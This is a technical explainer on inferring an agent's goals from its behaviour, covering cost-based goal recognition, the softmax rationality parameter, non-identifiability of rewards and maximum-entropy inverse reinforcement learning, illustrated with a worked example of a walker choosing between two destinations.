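# Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour when action costs and rationality are uncertain

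## The problem, with one worked example

Goal inference means working out from an agent's behaviour what it is trying to achieve. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a program, and the observer is whoever watches it. People infer goals all day without noticing. Researchers in automated planning, cognitive science, machine learning and econometrics have built formal methods for the same task, partly to explain how people do it and partly so that machines can anticipate what people and other machines around them will do.

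An action is usually consistent with several goals. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking along a street, stops, turns and runs back. She may have changed her mind about where to go or just finished an errand that nobody saw, or she may be erratic. To choose among these explanations, an observer has to make assumptions about what her actions cost her and how well she chooses among them. If she dislikes running, she presumably had a good reason to run. If she picks directions more or less at random, the turn reveals very little about her goal.

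The difficulty is easier to see in a smaller case, where the arithmetic can be exact. A walker sets out for one of two places, A or B. An observer sees only his first step, which is up some stairs, and must infer which place he is going to. A is 6 steps away by the stairs, and B is 5. The other route to A is a lane of 4 steps, 2 of them muddy, and the other route to B is a flat road of 6 steps.

### The vocabulary

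A state is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. The walker's state is the spot where he stands. An action is something the agent can do to move from one state to another, and the result sometimes depends partly on chance. The cost of an action is whatever the agent would rather avoid about it, such as effort, time or risk. A reward function assigns each state and action a number for how good it is for the agent, with costs counted as negative reward.

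A Markov decision process combines the states, the actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and the rewards. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In Baker and colleagues' golf example, the state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball; an action is a choice of club and shot; chance affects where the ball lands; and each shot costs 1. In their experimental mazes, a step north, south, east or west costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. Standing still also costs 1, to represent the agent's wish to make progress. The costs stop when the agent reaches its goal. A goal in a Markov decision process is therefore a very simple kind of reward function.

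The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. A reward r that arrives after t steps is worth γ^t × r now. The walker's γ is 1, so his costs add up without discounting.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Arora and Doshi (2021), in a survey of work on inferring rewards, use a simpler definition in which a policy maps each state to an action. A planner is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the agent's errors and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function and π is the policy. The observer can learn at most π from behaviour, and usually learns only part of it. The observer wants to infer R, or at least the part of R that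 concerns where the walker is heading, without knowing p.

The form of these partial observations varies between papers. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), the observer receives some of the agent's actions, in order, and never sees the state of the world directly. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, use locations instead, since on a map the location is the state. For one step up some stairs, observing the action gives the same information as observing the location.

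### Goal recognition, inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning

Three research communities have their own names for the task, and the names reflect real differences. *What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered, 2021), a survey of the field's assumptions, traces the planning-based approach to three groups that discovered it independently at around the same time, which helps explain why the vocabularies never merged.

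Goal recognition comes from automated planning. The observer starts with a list of candidate goals and a model of the world that includes action costs, and infers which goal the agent is pursuing. In the walker example, the candidates are A and B, and the observer assigns a probability to each.

Inverse planning, which comes from cognitive science, means inferring the goals or beliefs that would have led a planning agent to act as it did. Baker and colleagues proposed it as an account of how people understand one another, and tested it by comparing a model's inferences with those of human volunteers. The calculation can look identical to goal recognition, but inverse planning can in principle recover what the agent believes as well as what it wants.

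In machine learning, reinforcement learning trains a system to earn reward, and inverse reinforcement learning recovers the reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the inverse problem for agents that behave optimally. An observer applying this to the walker would have to infer how much he minds stairs and mud, as well as whether his goal is A or B. In goal recognition, the observer usually takes these action costs as given.

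### From costs to probabilities

Bayes' rule lets the observer turn the question round and ask how probable the observed actions would be under each goal:

P(G | O) = P(O | G) × P(G) / Σ P(O | G′) × P(G′)

Here G is a goal, O is the observed actions, and the sum runs over every candidate goal G′ so that the probabilities add up to 1. P(G) is the prior, or how probable the goal seemed before the agent moved. P(O | G) is the likelihood. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) rightly singles out the likelihood as the hard part, since it contains everything the observer assumes about costs and rationality.

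The simplest likelihood in common use depends on how far the agent has gone out of its way. A plan is a sequence of actions that ends at the goal. For each goal the observer works out two plan costs and subtracts:

cost difference = (cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions) − (cost of the cheapest plan of any kind)

and then turns the result into a score:

score = exp(−β × cost difference)

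where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The score stands in for P(O | G) in Bayes' rule. It need not be a probability itself, because dividing by the sum takes care of that. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, use this exponential form, and scoring by cost difference is still current: *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) applies it to agents moving on a grid.

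Subtracting the cost of the lowest-cost plan for each goal penalises a goal only for the extra cost of a detour. If the observer scored total cost alone, a near goal would score better than a far one even when the agent's steps lay on the best route to both.

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. Each extra unit of cost multiplies a goal's score by exp(−β). When β = 1, this factor is about 0.37, so a detour of two or three units nearly rules a goal out. When β = 0.1, it is about 0.90, so the same detour hardly matters. At β = 0, every score is 1, so the observer learns nothing from the action.

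This is a version of the softmax choice rule, which assumes that an action's probability grows exponentially with its value. It is called "soft" because the best action is the most probable but not certain. The rule can also apply to one action at a time. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), an action's probability is proportional to exp(−β × the cost of the best plan that follows it). The observer multiplies these probabilities along the whole path to infer both goals and beliefs.

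### The walker's goal, four ways

Suppose the observer thinks A and B equally likely beforehand, as goal-recognition researchers usually do, and assumes that every step costs 1 and that β = 1. The cheapest way to A by the stairs costs 6 and the cheapest way of any kind, the lane, costs 4. A's cost difference is 2 and its score is exp(−2) = 0.135. For B the stairs are already the cheapest way, at 5 against 6 for the road, so the cost difference is 0 and the score is exp(0) = 1. The equal priors cancel, which leaves

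P(A) = 0.135 / (0.135 + 1) = 0.12.

The walker is probably going to B. A person bound for A would have taken the lane.

Ramírez and Geffner's original formula measures the cost difference from the cheapest plan that avoids the observed actions. Masters and Sardina proved that the two measures differ only when every cheapest plan for a goal includes those actions. That is the case for B here, and the original formula would move P(A) only to 0.14.

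Now let the observer change one assumption at a time.

| What the observer assumes | Cost difference for A | Cost difference for B | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step costs 1, β = 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Every step costs 1, β = 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0.45 |
| The stair step and each muddy step cost 4, β = 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Every step costs 1, β = −1 | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |

Lowering β to 0.1 raises A's score to exp(−0.2) = 0.819 and P(A) to 0.819 / 1.819 = 0.45, so B still leads, but only narrowly. A less reliable walker might well have gone up the stairs on his way to A. As long as the priors are equal and β is positive, changing β affects the observer's confidence but not the order of the goals. Masters and Sardina give a larger example, a grid with three goals on which the agent has so far kept to an apparently optimal path towards one of them. Under Ramírez and Geffner's formula with β = 1, that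 goal gets a probability of 0.97. With β = 0.1 it gets 0.42, against 0.33 and 0.25 for the others, and the order of the three goals is unchanged.

When the priors are unequal, the choice of β can change which goal the observer considers more likely. If the observer had given A a probability of 0.6 before the walker moved, P(A) would be 0.17 with β = 1 and 0.55 with β = 0.1. There is no standard way to choose β. Masters and Sardina report that Ramírez used a value of 1 in his thesis and code, and left it to system builders to choose another.

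In the third row, the stair step and each muddy step cost 4. Reaching A now costs 4 + 5 = 9 by the stairs and 2 + 8 = 10 by the lane, so the stairs are the cheapest way there. Reaching B costs 4 + 4 = 8 by the stairs and 6 by the flat road. The cost differences have swapped, with the stairs now adding nothing to the cheapest route to A and 2 to the cheapest route to B, so P(A) is 1 / (1 + 0.135) = 0.88. Under these costs, a walker who takes the stairs is probably going to A and avoiding the mud.

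A cost far below 4 is enough to do this. If a stair step and a muddy step both cost k, the two goals are equally likely at k = 2.5. The observer infers P(A) = 0.27 at k = 2 and P(A) = 0.73 at k = 3. An observer who knows only that stairs and mud are "two or three times as bad" as flat ground therefore can't tell which goal is more likely.

The cost of the mud also affects the inference, although the walker never went near it. If the stair step cost 4 and mud cost no more than dry ground, A's cost difference would be 5 and B's would be 2, and P(A) would fall to 0.05. If only the mud cost 4, both differences would be 0 and P(A) would be 0.5. Neither change alone favours A. The inference depends as much on the actions the agent passed up as on those it took, and the observer has seen nothing of the actions it passed up.

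The last row keeps every step at 1 but assumes a walker who prefers worse routes, with β = −1. This case is deliberately unusual because goal-recognition formulas require a positive β, but the probabilities can still be calculated. A's score is exp(2) = 7.39 and B's is 1, so P(A) is 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88. The stairs suggest A because the lane is a shorter route there, and this walker prefers the longer one.

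### Different assumptions, same answer

The walker took the same step up the stairs in every row, but changing the assumed costs reversed the inferred goal, and so did changing the assumed rationality. The last two rows pose a further problem because they agree exactly. An observer who thinks the walker is sensible and dislikes mud will bet on A at the same odds as one who thinks he is contrary and doesn't mind mud. Yet they would disagree about nearly everything else. For example, the first would expect him to welcome a short dry lane, while the second would expect him to avoid it.

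The tie is exact to the last decimal partly because of the simple score, since the original formula would give 0.86 and 0.77. But exact ties do not depend on the choice of score. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner as one that treats every reward function as if its signs were reversed. Reversing the reward function's signs as well cancels this out, so the new planner and reward function produce the same policy as the original pair. At every junction, a walker who dislikes effort and chooses well therefore behaves just like one who enjoys effort and chooses badly.

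In practice, observers tend to settle the matter with their own cost model. Masters and Vered point out that researchers usually judge an agent's rationality by the observer's costs, so an agent acting rationally by its own costs can look irrational. For example, a walker who hates mud and is heading for A can look irrational to an observer who counts every step as 1. Baker and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their experiments. They gave their models the agent's cost function but never told the volunteers, reasoning that people bring such background knowledge. This is plausible for moving about in a maze, but less obviously so where costs are private, as with fatigue, embarrassment or a bad knee.

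Researchers disagree about what the observer should assume. The oldest planning-based view is that the agent takes the lowest-cost route and the observer knows the costs. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) still describes cost-based methods as relying on the agent's rationality. A softer view, the softmax rule, allows random errors but assumes that higher-cost errors are rarer. Ziebart and colleagues' *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) derived a form of this rule from a general principle of probability. Other researchers model how the agent plans and makes mistakes. For example, *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models agents that make partial plans and revise them as they go. Two other approaches are to learn the agent's habits from examples in which the observer already knows the goal, and to treat the action costs as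 unknown and infer them together with the goal. The most sceptical view is that no amount of observation can reveal goals without an assumption that observation cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann defend this view with a proof that, for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner fits the two together.

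## Assuming the agent takes the cheapest route and the costs are known

For decades, a program that recognised goals needed a library of stored plans, each labelled with its goal. The program found the plan that best matched the agent's actions and inferred that the agent had that plan's goal. People had to write the library, and in many settings they could not write a complete one. Masters and Sardina note that a typical city has too many possible routes to list, even from a fixed starting point.

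In goal recognition as planning, the observer supplies a model of the actions (what each one requires, changes and costs), the starting state and the candidate goals. A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, then generates plans on demand, so the observer does not need a plan library.

The observer can use the same model for any goal, including one that nobody has pursued before, and for routes that nobody has taken. Unlike a recogniser trained on demonstrations, this approach needs no record of past behaviour. The planner can also be replaced with a faster one, which makes recognition faster. The observer only has to assume that the agent is less likely to follow a plan the more it costs, not that the agent finds the cheapest plan. Where costs are publicly known, such as distance on a map or fuel in a tank, it is hard to think of a better default.

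### Ramírez and Geffner's method

Ramírez and Geffner published the method in two versions. The 2009 version keeps only the goals for which the observed actions fit a cheapest plan. The walker's stairs lie on the cheapest route to B but not on the cheapest route to A, so this version would keep only B. It rules out the true goal if the agent wastes a single step on the way there. The 2010 version instead gives each goal a probability.

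For each candidate goal G, the observer calls the planner twice. One call finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in the order they happened. The other finds the cheapest plan that omits at least one of them or performs them in a different order. Planners don't take observations as input, so Ramírez and Geffner rewrite the planning problem in a form that an ordinary planner can solve. They add facts that record how many of the observed actions the plan has performed so far. The first call requires the last of these facts to be true at the end of the plan, and the second requires it to be false.

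Call the two costs c(G, O) and c(G, not O), and let Δ be c(G, O) − c(G, not O). Ramírez and Geffner assume that a plan's probability falls exponentially with its cost, and that only the cheapest plan of each kind matters. An agent bound for G then acts as observed with probability

P(O | G) = exp(−β × c(G, O)) / [exp(−β × c(G, O)) + exp(−β × c(G, not O))] = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

This S-shaped function, a sigmoid, equals 0.5 when reaching the goal costs the same with or without the observed actions. It approaches 0 as including them costs more, and 1 as avoiding them costs more. Bayes' rule then turns these values into a probability for each goal.

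For the walker, with every step costing 1 and β = 1, the plans for A cost 6 by the stairs and 4 by the lane. So Δ = 2 and the sigmoid gives 1 / (1 + exp(2)) = 0.119. The plans for B cost 5 by the stairs and 6 by the road, so Δ = −1 and the sigmoid gives 0.731. In other words, someone bound for A would take the stairs about one time in eight, and someone bound for B nearly three times in four. With equal priors,

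P(A) = 0.119 / (0.119 + 0.731) = 0.14.

The simpler cost difference and the exponential score gave 0.12. Switching only to the sigmoid would raise that to 0.19, and the negative Δ for B then lowers it to 0.14. The two cost differences can also rank goals differently. Masters and Sardina give an example from the London Underground, in which a passenger boards a Circle Line train at Edgware Road and an observer spots her at Great Portland Street. King's Cross, Moorgate and Liverpool Street all lie further along the line. The simpler cost difference ranks the three stations equally, since she is on the cheapest route to each. Ramírez and Geffner's formula ranks King's Cross first, because going there the other way round the loop would be the longest detour.

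That conclusion follows from Bayes' rule, since she would have the least choice of route if she were heading to King's Cross. But the formula applies this reasoning inconsistently. On one of Masters and Sardina's grids, it gives the same score to a goal with only two cheapest routes as to a goal with 3,003. Seeing the agent on one particular route should be much stronger evidence for the goal with only two. The formula doesn't account for the number of routes because it considers only one cheapest plan of each kind.

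### Cheaper ways to compare goals

Two planner calls for every goal, repeated at every new observation, soon become slow. The simpler cost difference removes the more awkward call, since the observer can compute the cheapest cost of reaching each goal once and store it. On a map, Masters and Sardina show that the observer can drop the agent's past path as well:

difference = (cheapest cost from the agent's present location to the goal) − (cheapest cost from the start to the goal)

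The cost of the path walked so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the observer compares goals. After one step up the stairs, the walker is 5 steps from A and 4 from B. The differences are 5 − 4 = 1 for A and 4 − 5 = −1 for B. They are still 2 apart, so the exponential score gives P(A) = 0.12 as before. With the sigmoid, only the order of the goals is guaranteed to stay the same.

Masters and Sardina tested the formulas on 774 problems set in computer-game landscapes and room layouts. In the room layouts, Ramírez and Geffner's formula took about a minute or more per problem on average and sometimes ran past a three-minute limit. The single-observation formula took about three seconds and ranked the same goal first, or equal first. The choice of β depends on the size of the map. Routes in the room layouts cost 372 on average, and at that scale β = 1 tended to produce probabilities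 of 0 or 1, so Masters and Sardina used 0.1.

If the priors are equal, the same formula gives a radius around a goal within which that goal is certain to be the most probable. Let a be the lowest cost from the start to the goal, b the lowest cost from the start to a rival goal, and c the lowest cost between the two goals. The radius is (c + a − b) / 2, and if there are several rivals, the smallest result applies. For two goals 9 apart, at distances of 8 and 11 from the start, the radii are 3 and 6 respectively. Airport security staff who care about one boarding gate could watch only the people inside its radius.

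The drawback of this saving is that the formula ranks the goals the same way for a traveller who walks straight to a gate and one who visits every other gate first. It also fails when the agent's state includes more than its location. In one of Masters and Sardina's examples, a man at an airport may be going on holiday or planning to shoot an ambassador. An observer who earlier saw him load a gun should take that into account, but the formula leaves it out because it uses only his present location.

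Outside maps, the main obstacle is the difficulty of planning itself. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) proves that finding the goals with the smallest cost difference is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the problem's size, however long it takes. The paper argues that finding the cost of a cheapest plan is already this hard, and that including observations makes it no harder in this sense, because Ramírez and Geffner's rewriting turns planning with observations into an ordinary planning problem. Finding a route on an explicit map is much easier. The difficulty comes from models that describe states as combinations of facts, because a page of text can then represent more states than any computer could visit.

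One way round this is to count landmarks instead of computing plans, as Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019) do in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*. A landmark is a fact that must hold at some point in every plan for a goal. To test a fact, their program removes every action that could bring it about and checks whether the goal is still reachable in a simplified problem where actions never undo anything. If the goal is unreachable, the fact is a landmark. The program finds the landmarks once, then scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has achieved.

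In their example, an agent is stacking lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. It lifts E off A and puts it on D. Counting facts that were true from the start, the agent has now achieved 6 of the 10 landmarks for RED, 5 of the 10 for BED and 5 of the 11 for SAD, so RED has the highest share.

This count doesn't use action costs. Even a very wasteful plan has to pass every landmark, so the method works better on inefficient agents than a cost comparison does. But it also doesn't consider which avoidable route the agent chooses. The walker can reach either place without the stairs, so his first step doesn't help the method distinguish A from B.

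Meneguzzi and colleagues also compare costs, but they estimate them. Their program counts how many times a plan uses each action but ignores the order of the actions. It minimises total cost subject to linear conditions that every genuine plan satisfies, such as using at least one action from any set that no plan can avoid entirely. The program makes a second estimate by requiring the plan to include the observed actions, then takes the difference between the two. Each estimate is at or below the true cost, whether the counts are whole numbers or fractions, which are faster to compute. Adding conditions never makes an estimate less accurate. The observer can also let the program ignore a fixed share of the observations, in case some are sensor errors.

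They compared the three approaches on tasks from 12 planning domains. Agreement here is the number of goals that appear in both the recogniser's answer and a reference answer, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Observed behaviour | Ramírez and Geffner | Landmarks | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plans, no false observations | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Costlier plans, no false observations | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
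| Cheapest plans, some false observations | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Costlier plans, some false observations | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Ramírez and Geffner's method handles false observations badly because it looks for a plan that includes all of them. Landmark counting was by far the fastest of the three methods, but it needs plenty of observations. When the methods were given only a tenth of the actions in a cheapest plan, with no false observations, landmark counting scored 0.37 and the other two each scored 0.71. Meneguzzi and colleagues say their own method is twice as fast as Ramírez and Geffner's, but their figures show that it is slower. In the first row of the table, it takes 0.63 seconds per task and Ramírez and Geffner's takes 0.29.

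The benchmark assumes that the observer knows the action costs. Planning programs generated all the behaviour, and Meneguzzi and colleagues calculated the reference answers from the same costs that the recognisers used. High agreement with these answers therefore means that a recogniser closely approximates an ideal cost comparison. It does not show how well the recogniser would perform if the observer had the wrong costs or a model with missing actions.

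### Behaviour that is wasteful whatever the goal

Suppose a cook may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is a waste of time if the cook is making eggs, but it hardly shows that the cook is irrational. Heating the oven is a waste for all three dishes. Masters and Sardina, in their paper on irrational agents, base their definition of irrationality on this difference because an observer can apply it without knowing the real goal.

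Let O and O′ be two sequences of observations. O′ is strictly less rational than O if, for every candidate goal, the cheapest plan that includes O′ costs more than the cheapest plan that includes O. It is uniformly less rational if the extra cost is also the same for every goal. The simplest case is walking in a circle back to the same spot. Another is a zigzag that makes equal progress towards every goal but takes more steps than necessary.

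Masters and Sardina prove that under Ramírez and Geffner's formula, seeing this kind of waste makes the leading goal more probable, although it should presumably make an observer less sure where the agent is going.

For example, if two goals have cost differences of 0 and 2, equal priors and β = 1, the sigmoid gives 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 and 1 / (1 + 7.39) = 0.119, so the leading goal has a probability of 0.81. If the agent then walks in a circle that costs 2, the differences become 2 and 4, the sigmoid gives 0.119 and 0.018, and the leading goal's probability rises to 0.87. This happens because the 1 in the denominator reduces every score, but it reduces the leading goal's score by the largest proportion, since that goal has the smallest exponential term. As the agent wastes more, the exponential terms grow and the 1 matters less, so the leading goal's probability approaches 0.88. Without the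 1, the formula becomes the plain exponential score, which gives the leading goal a probability of 0.88 from the beginning.

Masters and Sardina show the effect on the three-goal grid described earlier. The agent follows what appears to be a cheapest path to goal 1, then keeps looping back to the cell it has reached. On the second visit to that cell, the probability of goal 1 rises from 0.969 to 0.984 with β = 1, and from 0.420 to 0.466 with β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, it then reaches 0.479 on the third visit and 0.482 by the tenth. Removing the 1 stops the rise, but the probability is then already at its highest value on the first visit, 0.984 with β = 1 and 0.482 with β = 0.1.

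On a second grid, the agent sets out towards goal 1 and then zigzags. With β = 1, the formula gives goal 3 a probability of 0.98 and, about six steps later, gives goal 1 more than 0.99. A security system that acted on either figure would be acting on weak evidence. This happens because, with a fixed β, each new turn counts as strong evidence even when the agent's earlier turns have led to no goal, a problem separate from the sigmoid.

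### Letting the behaviour set β

Masters and Sardina's remedy is to calculate β from what the agent has done so far. Their rationality measure is

RM = the largest value, over all candidate goals, of (cheapest cost to the goal) / (cheapest cost to the goal by way of the observed actions)

It equals 1 if the behaviour is efficient for at least one goal, and it falls towards 0 as the agent wastes effort on all of them. They took the ratio from an earlier recogniser by Vered and colleagues (2016), which used it directly as each goal's score. That works poorly for erratic agents. Added waste shrinks every ratio, but the ratio for the most distant goal shrinks most slowly, so the most distant goal eventually wins wherever the agent happens to be. Masters and Sardina keep only the largest ratio, and use it to set

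β = RM^κ

where κ is a positive constant that controls how quickly confidence drops. The score for each goal is then exp(−β × cost difference).

With κ = 2, looping now lowers the probability of goal 1, as one would expect. The probability falls from 0.98 on the first visit to 0.58 on the second, 0.43 on the third and 0.34 on the tenth, when the three goals are almost equally likely. The results for the zigzag path are more mixed.

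| Point on the zigzag path | Leading goal | Its probability with β fixed at 1 | Its probability with β self-adjusting | Self-adjusted β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 2 | Goal 3 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| 3 | Goal 2 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| 4 | Goal 1 | 0.995 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 5 | Goal 3 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.07 |

The observer no longer jumps from near-certainty about one goal to near-certainty about another, but the leading goal changes at exactly the same points as before. Masters and Sardina prove that, with equal priors, their formula always ranks the goals in the same order as Ramírez and Geffner's. It therefore lowers the observer's confidence in a wrong ranking without correcting it.

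They also state a theorem that the gap between any two goals narrows whenever behaviour becomes strictly less rational, but their own figures contradict it. Between points 3 and 4, the path becomes costlier for every goal and β falls, yet the gap between goals 1 and 3 widens from 0.10 to 0.47. The proof accounts for the fall in β but not for the change in the cost differences, which can outweigh it. When the agent loops, the cost differences all rise by the same amount, so the odds between any two goals do move closer to even.

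More seriously, the measure responds only to behaviour that looks wasteful for every goal on the list. The walker's stairs are the cheapest way to B when every step costs 1, so his RM is 1 and β stays at 1. If he is going to A and hates mud, the observer will be confidently wrong and the measure will not reveal the mistake. Masters and Sardina mention three reasons why an agent might seem irrational: it is trying to deceive, it really is irrational, or its costs are not the ones the observer assumed. Their formula flattens the probabilities in all three cases. That may be the best anyone can do with a deceptive agent, but when the observer has the costs wrong, flattening discards evidence that could have helped to correct them.

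*Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses the single-observation formula in its exponential form, with no adjustable β, to represent what an onlooker would infer from an agent's movements. It defines loitering, for instance, as aimless behaviour at roughly the radius of maximum probability around a dangerous goal. In the experiment, 30 people watched videos of agents and pressed a button when they became suspicious. Loitering kept them suspicious for longest. The paper acknowledges that goal recognition can flag irrational behaviour as a problem but cannot solve it.

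### How people compare with these recognisers

*Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (2022) describes an experiment by Berkovitz and Parush in which people in many cases recognised a goal faster from an inefficient movement than from an efficient one. Thirty people watched a robot arm move towards one of two equally distant objects and pressed a key as soon as they thought they knew which. The arm followed seven paths to each object, ranging from a straight line to a deep curve. People tended to answer fastest when the path kept furthest from the other object. For one object that path was the straight line, but for the other it was the most roundabout path. This casts doubt on the idea that people recognise goals by comparing costs, because the goals of efficient movements should then be easy to recognise.

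The paper then compares these response times with the point at which each recogniser settled on the correct object. Ramírez and Geffner's formula, Vered and colleagues' ratio and the single-observation formula all settled at the same points, which accounted for 39% of the variation in human response times. For one of the two objects alone, they accounted for only 9%.

A hybrid recogniser did better. It checks whether the movement matches a stored path and, if not, calculates the cost of joining the nearest stored path and continuing cheaply from there. With no stored paths, it reduces to an ordinary cost comparison. The hybrid accounted for 69% of the variation, but its library contained all 14 paths, including the observed one, and *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* acknowledges that any library-based recogniser would probably have done as well. In a fairer test that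 left the observed path out of the library, the figure rose to 80%.

The proposed explanation is that participants, who saw all 14 paths in random order, built up a mental library as they went along. Nobody tested this directly, and the comparison is based on 14 data points from one task. A simpler possible explanation is that people just notice when the arm moves away from the other object. Either way, the response times depended on more than the cost of the path.

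## Assuming the agent is nearly rational, with random errors

People misjudge distances, get distracted and turn back for their keys. An observer who assumes that they always take the cheapest route will sooner or later see someone do something that should have been impossible. The softmax choice rule gives every action some probability, and gives worse actions less:

π(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

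π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the value of taking that action and then continuing towards the goal, with costs counted as negative. The sum runs over every action a′ available in s.

The rule has several advantages. It treats no action as impossible, so one slip cannot rule out the true goal. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider this important for modelling people, who often fall short of the best plan in complex tasks. The rule also gives the observer a likelihood for every action, as Bayes' rule requires. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that varying β covers the whole range from random to perfect choice. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists studies outside goal inference that used the rule to explain how people bet,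 how they look at adverts and how the brain makes decisions.

If every step costs 1, β = 1 and there are only two routes to each place, the rule gives the walker a 0.119 probability of taking the stairs if he is going to A and 0.731 if he is going to B, the same as Ramírez and Geffner's formula. The two calculations agree when the agent makes one choice between two routes, but differ when it makes several choices, because the value of an action then depends on how the agent will choose later. Two research traditions separately derived the same equation for this dependence.

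### Perfect choices and hidden preferences

The econometric derivation starts with an agent that makes no mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces it to Rust's work in 1987, which extended a theory of one-off choices to sequences of choices. An agent that always picks the best action should always do the same thing in the same state. But people do different things in what looks like the same state, so a model that allows only the best action gives such data a probability of zero.

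Rust's solution was to assume that the observer sees only part of the state. The agent also knows a preference shock ε(a) for each action a, such as a whim or a sore knee. The reward for action a is r(s, a) + ε(a), where r is the part that the observer can model. The agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). Its choice is deterministic but looks random to anyone who cannot see the shocks.

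The softmax rule follows if the shocks are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the proof. With β = 1, the probability that a shock is below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Adding Q(s, a) to the shock shifts the curve, so the probability that the action's total value is below x is exp(−exp(−(x − Q(s, a)))). The best total is below x only if all of them are, so the observer multiplies these probabilities together:

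exp(−exp(−x) × Σ exp(Q(s, a)))

The highest total of Q(s, a) plus its Gumbel shock also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted by log Σ exp(Q(s, a)). If the shocks average zero, this shift equals the expected value of the best option. A similar calculation shows that action a is best with probability exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)), which is the softmax rule. Larger shocks are equivalent to a smaller β.

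An agent that plans ahead knows that new shocks will arrive in the next state and that it will respond to them. The value of a state, averaged over the shocks, is therefore

V(s) = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q(s, a))

and the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where the second sum runs over the possible next states s′. Together these make up the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation, which describes perfect planning without shocks, has the largest Q(s, a) in place of the logarithm. The soft value is never lower than the ordinary maximum, and exceeds it by at most (1/β) × the logarithm of the number of actions. When γ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. A computer can find it by starting from any guess and applying the equation repeatedly, which shrinks the error by at least a factor of γ each time. The policy is then

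π(a | s) = exp(β × (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

which is the softmax rule written more compactly.

For a walker going to A, the stairs have a value of −6 and the lane −4, so V is log(exp(−6) + exp(−4)) = −3.87. This is slightly better than the −4 he would get by always taking the lane, because on some days the stairs suit him better.

Rawat and Rust acknowledge that two of the assumptions were made for convenience. Normally distributed shocks would be just as natural, but they don't lead to such a simple formula. The shocks must also be independent from one moment to the next, although real ones can persist, such as a sore knee that usually lasts all day.

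### The least committed policy

Ziebart and colleagues reached the same equation in 2008 and 2010 without mentioning hidden preferences. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the observer describes behaviour by its features, such as the number of stairs, muddy steps and dry steps in a trip. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the observer infers the weights.

Any policy that produces the same average feature totals as the demonstrations earns the same reward as the demonstrator, whatever the weights are. Many policies pass this test, so the observer needs a way to choose among them. The maximum-entropy principle selects the policy that spreads its probability as evenly as the data allow. Entropy measures this spread:

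H(π) = −Σ π(a | s) × log π(a | s)

Maximising entropy is meant to avoid building in any pattern that the data do not require. Gleave and Toyer mention a more formal justification. If an opponent may choose the true distribution from all those that fit the data, the maximum-entropy choice gives the observer the smallest expected loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gave to what happens.

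To solve the problem, the observer attaches a penalty to each mismatch in the feature totals. The penalties that make the totals match turn out to be the reward weights. At a single state, the remaining task is to find probabilities q(a) that maximise

Σ q(a) × Q(s, a) + H(q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives Q(s, a) − log q(a) − 1 − η = 0, where the constant η makes the probabilities add up to 1. So q(a) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), and substituting this back gives a maximum of log Σ exp(Q(s, a)). Repeating this step backwards from the end of the task produces the soft Bellman equation with β = 1. A separate β is unnecessary because doubling every reward weight has the same effect as doubling β.

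A program guesses the weights, solves the soft Bellman equation and calculates the feature totals that the resulting policy would produce. It then adjusts the weights to bring those totals closer to the ones in the demonstrations. If real walkers climb three stairs per trip and the model predicts five, the program increases the penalty for stairs and repeats the calculation. Each small adjustment makes the demonstrations more probable under the model, so the method is a form of maximum-likelihood estimation.

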